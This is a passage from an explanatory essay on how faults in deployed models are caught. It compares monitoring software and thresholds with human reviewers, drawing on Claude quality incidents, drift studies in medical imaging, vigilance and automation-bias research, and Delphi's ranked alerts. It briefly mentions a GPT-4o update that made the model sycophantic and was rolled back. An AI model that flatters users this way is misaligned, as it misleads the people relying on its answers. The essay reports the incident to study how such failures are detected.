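The fewer requests are misrouted, the more test answers it takes to detect the fault. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of a test's questions, but only 40% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by about a third of a percentage point, and a tester would need over 60,000 answers to distinguish the drop from chance with reasonable confidence. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 6.4 points, and about 160 answers would be enough. A real test may not pass through the faulty servers at all. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems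 to catch errors like this one.

The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. At a constant 0.8% chance per request, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have the same 30% chance of at least one bad answer. In practice, the errors were less evenly spread, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before. Some people had a run of poor answers while others had no trouble, so their reports contradicted one another.

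Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer can miss those mistakes. Spot checks and trial releases to small groups also failed to stop the bugs. The company's privacy controls slowed the investigation because engineers could not freely read conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback.

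User reports also helped Anthropic work out which models were affected. It first confirmed the word-choice bug in a small model, Haiku 3.5. It later noticed complaints about another model, Opus 3, that fitted the same bug, and withdrew the faulty code there as well. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than two weeks after the bug began. Users could tell that answers had got worse, but engineers still had to find out why.

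### When input alerts and performance part company

An operator might look for such problems by checking whether the inputs have changed and whether the model's measured performance has declined. Hospital research shows that either can happen without the other.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Ontario took between 2016 and 2020. A model scored each image for 14 findings. Kore and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with a finding than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

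They also tested for drift without needing correct answers. Software compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers, added the model's 14 outputs, and compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones. Both sets moved forward in time, with a 30-day gap between them.

When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs quickly became common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The paper calls both changes "obvious to human radiologists". The average AUROC barely moved. The drift test raised a delayed alert, then another when the first wave ended. The second alert would be expected with a moving baseline, because by then the older images also came from the pandemic.

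Radiologists could therefore see the change plainly, while the drift test detected it late and the AUROC didn't show it. The AUROC could still have been accurate, since the model may have kept recognising its 14 findings as well as before. But COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the model was missing the new disease.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial drift by adding extra patients of a chosen kind. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With samples of 4,000 images, which a small clinic might need months to collect, the test detected a 40% increase in men, but with samples of 500 it missed every increase in men that the researchers tried.

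Later work shows one performance measure improving while another gets worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, published in July 2026, tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The model's AUROC improved slightly, from 0.860 on the 2016 and 2017 training data to an average of 0.875 over the next six years, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

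The two results are compatible because the AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If the model overstated every patient's chance of admission by four percentage points, the ranking would stay the same, but a hospital with 200 emergency patients a day would prepare eight beds too many. A bed manager would probably notice that before anyone watching the AUROC.

Input monitors can also correctly detect a change that has no effect on the model's answers. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed such changes in two chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h. Its last layer multiplies h by a fixed table of weights, W, and adds a constant to produce the outputs. Adding a change δ to h leaves the outputs the same, however large δ is, if Wδ = 0, because then W(h + δ) = Wh. A monitor on h raised an alert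 for all six of these changes, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

The opposite failure appeared in an exploratory test with two other models. Badea and colleagues shifted each model's outputs directly by three different amounts. The internal monitor missed all six shifts, although the four larger ones made the predicted probabilities less accurate. In the first pair of models, the same kind of monitor detected five of the six. The researchers also distorted images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them. For the first pair of models, the internal monitor raised an alert in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%.

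These results come from a stress test on public images, not a hospital trial, and the first pair of models fell short of a preset quality standard. But the demonstration that an input alert can be harmless is algebraic, so it doesn't depend on how good the models were. An input alert is a reason to investigate, and an operator who treats every alert as evidence of harm will waste a lot of reviewers' time. The absence of input alerts is weak evidence that the model still works.

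### Would a better metric have caught them?

We can easily name a metric that would have worked in each of the three cases. Allegheny County could have compared the share of zeros in each live input with the share in the training records. OpenAI could have scored the update for sycophancy, and after the rollback it began adding such a test to its release process. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones.

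This reply is serious because none of these metrics required a new discovery. Missing data is among the first things an engineer might check. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but had not made any of this work part of its release process. We can fairly conclude from these two cases that the organisations lacked a particular check, but not that software could not have found the fault.

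It is hard to know which check to build before a failure happens. Seven months after the first postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three further changes, made in March and April 2026. Users had again noticed the problems first. Their early reports again looked like normal variation, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced them at first.

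One change contained a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Another change added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but after users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

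The remaining change reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, to make it faster. The evaluations had correctly shown that this slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced waiting. Anthropic considered this a good trade, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change about a month later. No metric could have determined how much intelligence users would give up for speed.

These faults differed from those of 2025, so it isn't surprising that checks designed after the earlier bugs missed them. A metric built after a failure mainly protects against the same failure. Having a model review the code may partly avoid this problem, because it doesn't require a metric for each possible fault. When Anthropic gave the code containing the reasoning bug to a newer model, Opus 4.7, along with the surrounding code it needed, the model found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. But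 Anthropic already knew which changes to examine, and it did not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound code.

Adding metrics also has drawbacks. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, point out that performance can change within subgroups while the overall figure stays the same, which is a reason to monitor each group. However, setting a threshold for each group may require more data, and the operator has to correct for the number of tests. Suppose the insurer divided its business into 50 districts with 2% of the claims each. With limits of three standard deviations, the 50 charts together would give a false alarm about every two weeks, compared with every two years for a single chart. Each district's chart would also be much noisier, because it would be based on only about 67 claims a day.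 It would show a jump to 50% refusals at once, but could take a long time to show a rise from 12% to 15%.

Feng and colleagues describe a further problem that better standard metrics do not solve. Their example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors trust it, they arrange more follow-up for patients at high risk, and some of those patients then stay well. The model's warnings look wrong because people acted on them. They show that an operator has to account for the treatment each patient received, or the monitor can raise false alarms or miss a real decline in the model's performance.

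### Cases chosen because people were right

Hindsight can also make people's unease look more predictive than it was. Companies write postmortems when something has gone wrong, and readers remember the ones in which somebody had sensed it. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it does not say how often testers felt uneasy about the updates other than the sycophantic one. Their unease was an excellent warning if they felt it only about that update, but it was of little use as a warning if they felt it about all five.

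Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing the first user reports from ordinary feedback, which implies that people also complain when nothing has changed. Users were right about a real decline in both postmortems, but neither gives the number of complaints that led nowhere, so nobody outside the company can calculate the precision of user complaints.

Relying on published accounts probably also hides successes of automated monitoring. An engineer who quickly fixes a broken data feed after an alert has little reason to publish an account of it. The three cases therefore show that people sometimes notice faults that thresholds miss, but not how often this happens or whether people usually outperform thresholds.

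The Allegheny study is less affected by this problem because De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed decisions on both correct and incorrect scores, including cases where workers went along with a mistake. It is also the only one of the three that gives rates for what people did. But those rates come from experienced workers who could see the original records and made a decision on every report.

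## What do human reviewers miss?

People who audit a deployed model usually have a duller job than the Allegheny call workers. They read hundreds of files, nearly all of which have nothing wrong with them, often with the model's answer already on the screen. Psychologists have found that each of these conditions can make people miss things they would otherwise catch.

### Rare faults

The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it does appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures made from overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

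Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists. With these additions, about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed the first time were found by all six.

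False alarms changed in the opposite direction. They rose from 20% at work to 27% in the session, although that difference could be due to chance. This pattern suggests that people require stronger evidence to report something they rarely see.

Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers in the session. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made the radiologists more careful at work. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, reports no prevalence effect even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, so it is probably real in many jobs, even if its size varies.

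For the insurer, the effect would be worst in the random audit. About 30% of the flagged files are faulty, compared with 0.7% of all decisions. An audit of 1,000 random files contains about seven faults, and handlers who missed 30% of them would find five. The insurer would then estimate 490 faults a month instead of 700. (Reading a claim is not the same as searching a picture, so the 30% is only an illustration.)

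Faults are rare, and each kind of fault is rarer still. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the insurer's volume, any kind of fault that affects fewer than 150 decisions a month would be in the rarest group.

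Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The older explanation, described above, is that people become more inclined to answer "nothing there". In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of the analyses. However, the participants worked online at home, and even the rarer targets appeared in 10% of searches, far more often than faults in the insurer's audit.

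The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe's group, which included pairing searchers and making them answer more slowly. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms.

### Long watches

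*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test in which people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements, sometimes for over two hours. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive that long without making mistakes. Psychologists call the decline in performance during a watch the vigilance decrement.

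A reviewer's detection rate can fall for two reasons, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) separate in *The vigilance decrement* using signal detection theory. The reviewer may become worse at telling faulty files from sound ones (lower sensitivity), or may start to demand more evidence before reporting a fault (a stricter criterion). Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faulty files in the morning and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, but catches only 60% of faulty files by late afternoon. If the rate of wrong flags has fallen to about 3%, the standard model attributes the whole change to a stricter criterion. If it is still 10%, the reviewer has become less able to tell the files apart.

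An operator who records only the faults caught cannot tell whether a reviewer is tired or is applying too strict a criterion for querying a file. Clearer instructions about when to query could correct a strict criterion, but a tired reviewer probably needs a break. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, and say its cause remains unsettled after more than 75 years.

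Mackworth's signals were brief, so the vigilance results apply most directly to people who watch live alerts, such as security analysts. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes these analysts' work as monotonous and most of their alerts as false positives. The results apply less directly to claims handlers, because a claims file stays on the screen until the handler closes it. The prevalence effect applies more widely, because it also occurs when people can look for as long as they like.

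### Deferring to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount evidence against it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this bias stops clinicians from noticing that an AI has started to fail. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but over four blocks of ten recordings its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%.

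The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so 58% accuracy means they overruled it more often than not. But in each of the last three blocks, their accuracy with the AI's advice was below their unassisted accuracy. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

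Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This commonly recommended precaution did not help overall. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers stayed about as accurate as before, even as their confidence fell, so they lost accuracy when they revised them. For the insurer's audit, this is a reason to hide the model's decision altogether and record the handler's first judgement.

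The decline was much faster than most real declines would be. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so the mismatch may explain part of the result there.

An earlier experiment on mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did worse when the suggestion was wrong, though their accuracy dropped less, from 82% to 46%.

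Explanations may not help reviewers either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations marked on the images did not significantly reduce the loss.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. If the insurer's handlers can confirm a refusal with one click but have to write a paragraph to reverse it, the insurer should expect them to confirm too many refusals.

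There is good reason to doubt that such results generalise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks and no knowledge of them. The four that found no bias all tested experts on work that suited them, and three of the nine that did the same found much weaker bias. The Allegheny workers, who often corrected scores that were too low, fit this pattern. The mammogram and heart-sound experiments fit it less well, because they tested clinicians on clinical tasks. But neither involved live patients, and in both the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would presumably accept.

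People may also defer to a monitor when it raises no alert. In RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), the consultant Leigh Coney argues that staff come to treat the absence of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong, and stop checking. This is plausible, but Coney offers no data. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that overseers need.

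### When reviewers disagree

Two experts reading the same file may reach different verdicts. In the mammography study, the six radiologists split on eight of the 15 cancers that had been missed in clinical practice, even when they knew that many of the cases showed cancer. Reviewers also differ in face matching. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research led by David Dobolyi that found that people vary widely in their ability to tell faces apart, and that facial-recognition algorithms agree most with the people who are best at it. A reviewer who disagrees with such a system may therefore be someone who is poor at telling faces apart.

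Organisations often report the percentage of cases on which reviewers agree. This figure can be misleading when anomalies are rare. Suppose two handlers independently read the same 1,000 claims, and each judges ten decisions to be faulty:

| | Second handler: faulty | Second handler: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handler: faulty | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First handler: sound | 8 | 982 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

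The two reviewers agree on 984 of the 1,000 files, or 98.4%. But if each had called ten files faulty at random, they would still agree on 98.02% on average. The chance that both would call a given file faulty is 0.01 × 0.01, and the chance that both would call it sound is 0.99 × 0.99, which add up to 0.9802.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

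κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.984 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.19. The handlers agree on nearly every file without a fault, but on only two of the 18 files that at least one of them called faulty.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the anomalies are. If each handler had called half the files faulty and they had still agreed on 98.4%, kappa would be 0.97. An insurer therefore shouldn't compare the kappa from its random audit with the kappa from its flagged queue as if both measured only the handlers' skill. A high kappa also doesn't show that the handlers are right, because two people who learned the rules from the same incorrect manual can agree perfectly.

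### The case for rules

These weaknesses raise the question of whether judgement adds anything to a good rule. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for rules in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of combining information about a person, for example to predict whether a prisoner would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms an impression. In mechanical prediction, a formula or other fixed procedure combines the facts and always gives the same answer for the same facts.

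Many such comparisons followed. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, considered 136 of them and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the experts. The meta-analysis of this research, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), also covers 136 studies, all on human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate, but it was substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. When the two methods are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable in practice because it costs less to run and isn't affected by fatigue.

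This is strong evidence against leaving a repeated, well-defined prediction to an expert's impression, but much weaker evidence for the thresholds most monitors use. Researchers could check the formulas in these studies against known outcomes, while the insurer's 15% limit may never have been checked at all.

The studies also specify in advance what the expert has to predict, and later establish whether the prediction came true. But organisations want reviewers partly to catch failures that nobody has specified. At the insurer, no formula accounted for the court ruling on blocked drains until somebody read it and saw that it mattered. Because the studies compare how well experts and formulas combine a given set of facts, they cannot show who would notice that a fact is missing.

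### Broken legs

Meehl gave an example of this himself. Suppose a formula predicts with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in its data, so any sensible person would overrule it.

Reviewers also overrule sound predictions for much worse reasons than a broken leg, which is unusually easy to verify and practically settles the question. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants scored 81%, when they would have scored 90% by simply accepting its advice. The same people who later trusted the AI too much when it was failing must have rejected between about a tenth and a fifth of its correct answers in this block.

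Whether a reversal helps on average depends on how many of the reversed decisions were really wrong. If it is fewer than half, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. Suppose a handler correctly recognises 90% of faulty decisions and 90% of sound ones, and reverses every decision that looks faulty:

| | Faults before review | Faults corrected | Sound decisions wrongly reversed | Faults after review |
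|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged decisions | 300 | 270 | 70 | 100 |
| 99,000 unflagged decisions | 400 | 360 | 9,860 | 9,900 |

In the flagged queue, the handler removes two-thirds of the errors. Reviewing the unflagged decisions with the same skill, the handler increases the number of errors about 25-fold. A handler who demanded stronger evidence there would do much less damage, which is why Evans and colleagues think caution about rare events is usually sensible. In cancer screening, however, that caution leads to missed tumours.

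Another weakness in the argument that people are needed to catch unspecified failures is that people may miss them too. The heart-sound experiment came close to testing this. Nobody told the participants that the AI would deteriorate, and few of them noticed. They judged one recording at a time, which made it hard to detect a change in the error rate. For the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, software could have detected the change by counting how often their first answers disagreed with the AI, since every correct first answer in the last block would have been a disagreement. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, with tools that track shifts across many patients, may be better placed than busy doctors to detect such malfunctions.

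### Which checker is likelier to miss what

The weaknesses of people and thresholds are therefore partly complementary. In the table below, "experiment" means that researchers measured what the checker in the middle column missed. No experiment gave the same anomalies to both software and reviewers, so in every row the claim that the other checker would do better is inferred rather than measured. The claim also assumes that the other checker looks in the right place. A reviewer who never opens a file from a small district cannot notice a fault there, and the next section describes public-health reviewers who overlooked small regions.

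| Kind of anomaly | Likelier to miss it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known but rare fault among many sound files | Reviewer | Experiment (Evans and colleagues) |
| Brief signal late in a long watch | Reviewer | Experiment (Mackworth's clock test and its successors) |
| Wrong answer from a model with a good reputation | Reviewer who sees the answer | Experiment (Schlicker and colleagues) |
| Gradual loss of accuracy over many cases | Reviewer who judges one case at a time | Experiment (Schlicker and colleagues) |
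| Small, lasting rise in refusals, such as 12% to 12.6% | Reviewer | Reasoning |
| New correct answers for unchanged inputs, as after the court ruling | Software that tracks only inputs | Experiment (Solozobov's artificial drift) |
| Severe fault in a small group | Software with one overall threshold | Reasoning |
| Fault for which nobody has defined a measure, such as the wrong appeal deadline | Software | Reasoning, with a few published cases |
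| Suspicious pattern across files that each look normal | Both, unless somebody tells the software what to match or one reviewer sees several of the files | Reasoning |

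## What happened when both examined the same material?

A fair test would give monitoring software and expert reviewers the same cases from a live model, keep each from seeing the other's answers, and compare both sets of answers with the ground truth. Studies at Microsoft, at Carnegie Mellon University, in a Pittsburgh hospital and on two AI benchmarks come close, but each lacks at least one of these conditions.

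### Who reported the faults at Microsoft

Microsoft runs cloud services built on language models, including OpenAI's GPT series. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined who reported incidents on these services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of them, and automated monitors reported the rest. On Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

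One monitor described in the paper raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. That rule can catch an outage, but it misses a fluent wrong answer because the call itself hasn't failed. Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones who reported bad answers. They partly blame monitors adapted from older kinds of service, and note that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Monitors might therefore miss fewer bad answers as Microsoft improves them.

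False alarms were also more common on the generative AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% on other services. Chen and colleagues link human reporting to the many incidents that engineers had to pass between teams. On average, incidents on the generative AI services took about 70% longer to bring under control than those on other services.

These figures come from live services, but they don't show what monitors or people would have caught alone. A customer has little reason to report an outage that engineers are already fixing, so people might also have noticed many of the incidents credited to monitors. Faults that neither noticed are missing from the data. Most incidents also had little to do with answer quality. Among the severe ones Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 14.5% involved invalid model output, and the rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments.

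### Tens of thousands of alerts a day

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon collects public-health figures, such as cases, hospital admissions and deaths, for US counties, states and the country as a whole. Its reviewers check the data for errors and signs of outbreaks. The group had the insurer's problem on a much larger scale, with three reviewers for up to 5 million data points a day, although its data don't come from a deployed AI model. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group tried alerts, then manual inspection, then a mixture of software and people.

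The alerting system calculated each figure's z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the recent average, and raised an alert if the score was too large. The average came from a rolling window, so the system adapted to each stream of data, but it still produced tens of thousands of alerts a day.

The volume of data could explain much of this. Suppose the limit were three standard deviations and all 5 million figures followed a normal distribution. About 13,500 figures would cross the limit by chance every day. At ten seconds each, checking them would take more than 37 hours. Delphi's reviewers found that the alerts gave them little reason to keep reading.

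The group tried merging related alerts, usually by indicator, so that all the alerts about hospital admissions, for example, would appear together. This hid important data, because it was hard to know in advance which grouping would be useful. Grouping by indicator works for a fault at a data provider, which may affect one indicator in hundreds of counties. But an outbreak may affect several indicators in one county, so its alerts would be split across groups.

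The reviewers then abandoned the alerts and went back to inspecting charts by hand for 120 weeks. They chose what to inspect by intuition, for example because of something they had heard on the news. When they saw a spike, they had to click down through states and counties to find its source, often by trial and error.

According to Joshi and colleagues, the reviewers missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in indicators that the interface did not display first. Officials and other users of Delphi's data had expected this, and some wanted the group to check every region systematically. The paper gives no count of the missed events, but reviewers who chose charts by intuition would have left many unopened. The alerts had covered far more of the data, but there were too many for anyone to read.

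### Ranking in place of alerts

The group replaced both systems with a ranked list. Software scores each figure by how far it departs from what the group expects and puts the highest scores first. Reviewers read down the list until they think the remaining entries aren't worth their time. They still decide what each anomaly means. For instance, a sharp rise in admissions could come from an outbreak or from a new policy on how hospitals record admissions.

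The insurer could do the same with its 1,000 flagged claims, 300 of which are faulty. If the handlers have time to read only 200 and the files are in no particular order, they will find about 60 faulty claims. If the software puts the most suspicious files first and half of the top 200 are faulty, they will find 100 in the same time. The 400 faulty claims that the software didn't flag would remain undiscovered unless the handlers had time to read past the first 1,000 files.

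Ranking may also reduce the prevalence effect described earlier, because a good ranked list concentrates the anomalies in the part people read. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether this made Delphi's reviewers more accurate.

### Two objections to thresholds

Joshi and colleagues argue that fixing the thresholds would not have saved the alerting system. They call their two reasons the prescriptive alerting fallacy and the threshold fallacy.

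In the prescriptive alerting fallacy, an operator responds to useless alerts by adjusting the monitor's settings until the alerts match what reviewers expect to see. The monitor then finds the kinds of anomaly reviewers already know about and misses other kinds. Joshi and colleagues think software should instead measure how far the data depart from expectation, without specifying what an anomaly looks like.

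Their own system only partly avoids this problem. Someone has to define the expected data, and the group typically modifies the method every month. Reviewers can also filter out data they consider unimportant, such as indicators a provider no longer maintains. This is sensible, but a filter can hide an unfamiliar anomaly, just as a badly tuned alert can.

The threshold fallacy concerns the information an alert discards. A figure just past its limit and a figure far beyond it both produce an alert, so a reviewer with thousands of alerts doesn't know where to start. If the first few dozen are uninteresting, the reviewer also can't tell whether the day is quiet or the threshold is badly set. With a ranked list, the reviewer starts with the most extreme cases. If even those look ordinary, the day is probably quiet, at least for the kinds of anomaly the score can measure.

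On any one day, showing reviewers the 50 highest scores gives them the same cases as setting a threshold just below the 50th score. But a fixed threshold could produce 50 alerts one day and 5,000 the next. With a ranked list, reviewers choose the cut-off each day after they have seen some of the cases.

The reply does show that the choice of score matters a lot. Ten extra deaths would be alarming in a small county but could be ordinary variation in California, so a list sorted by raw numbers would mostly contain large states. Joshi and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare the priority of alerts across millions of streams. An operator that already had a way to do this might get much of the benefit by sorting its existing alerts.

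### What "54 times faster" measures

The group first tried the ranked list alone, as a simple page of charts, for 30 weeks. It then built an interface around the list and evaluated the whole system for three months, during which it added filters, then summary maps, then a history of each score. It publicly registered its evaluation plan beforehand, so it could not choose the most flattering measures afterwards.

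Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast with the new system as they had during the manual period. They recorded as many as 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. They generally spent more time on each row of data as the group added features, so the increase did not come from skimming.

The 54-fold gain comes from comparing people who worked from a ranked list with people who explored charts by hand. The paper's abstract describes it as an improvement over "traditional alert-based methods", although the reviewers had stopped using alerts by the time the baseline period began. The result is good evidence that software can help people find things to record, but it does not show how ranking compares with a usable set of alerts.

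Some of the gain also came from the interface. Reviewers were five times as fast as with the ranked list alone according to the results section, or six times according to the conclusion. The list alone would then account for a gain of roughly 9 to 11 times. Part of the interface's contribution may be unrelated to detection. One reviewer recalled spending a good amount of time scrolling, sorting and documenting under the earlier systems, and the new system provided a standard form for recording events.

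A higher rate of recorded events also does not necessarily mean a higher rate of true ones. The group had no ground truth, and one problem can produce many records. For example, if a provider sends faulty data for 40 counties, a diligent reviewer could record 40 events with a single cause.

Some signs suggest that the records were good. Reviewers made no corrections to them during the three months, compared with at least three over a similar period with the list alone. They also used the new system to record wider patterns, such as repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several counties of Puerto Rico. When the group reanalysed these patterns, they matched notable public-health events. The lack of corrections is weaker evidence, since it could also mean that nobody had reason to look at the records again.

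The paper lists only three reviewers, and the core team that developed the system included two reviewers. The reviewers knew which system they were using, had gained experience since the manual period, and were looking at data from different months. These problems could easily explain a twofold difference but probably not a 54-fold one, so it seems safe to conclude that the new system made recording much faster. But the paper gives no figure for how many events in small regions the reviewers still missed, though missing such events was one of the main faults of the manual method.

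### Fifteen physicians and 222 alerts

Delphi did not measure what share of its original alerts were worth raising. An older study of hospital care measured this for a different kind of alert. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes software built to find unusual treatment decisions for patients who had just had heart surgery. *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, dates the study to 2009.

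The software learned from the records of 2,878 earlier patients. For each laboratory test and drug, a model estimated how likely doctors were to order it for a patient in a given condition. If x is the patient's condition and y is the doctors' decision, the anomaly score is

1 − P(y | x)

If doctors give the blood thinner heparin to 95% of similar patients, leaving it out has a probability of 0.05 and a score of 0.95. The software scored each decision twice, once from the patient's condition before the decision and once from the condition a day later, and kept the lower score. A decision that looked odd at first but made sense the next day therefore received a low score.

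Hauskrecht and colleagues selected 222 alerts about 100 later patients and showed them to 15 physicians experienced in this kind of care. Three physicians judged each alert, and it counted as useful if at least two thought so.

| What the software questioned | Alerts | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test that nobody ordered | 101 | 67 (66%) |
| A drug that doctors continued | 66 | 32 (48%) |
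| A drug that doctors left out | 55 | 22 (40%) |
| Total | 222 | 121 (55%) |

The physicians found 25% of the lowest-scoring alerts useful, compared with 66% of the highest-scoring ones. (Valko gives 19% and 72%, but the trend is the same.) A hospital could therefore benefit modestly from ranking these alerts. In a random pair of one useful and one useless alert, the useful one would have the higher score about 64% of the time.

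Some of the alerts show why both software and people were needed. One patient taking levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, had an order for a week's supply. The patient stayed in hospital longer than expected, but nobody renewed the order. The software flagged the gap, and the physicians agreed that the alert was correct.

In another case, the software recommended heparin for a patient two days after surgery, which would normally be right. But this patient was bleeding and had gone back to the operating theatre, so a blood thinner could have been dangerous. This was recorded only in the doctors' written notes, which the software did not read. The software also recommended stopping another blood thinner, warfarin, because a patient's blood test result was high, but the physicians knew that the target is higher for patients with a mechanical heart valve.

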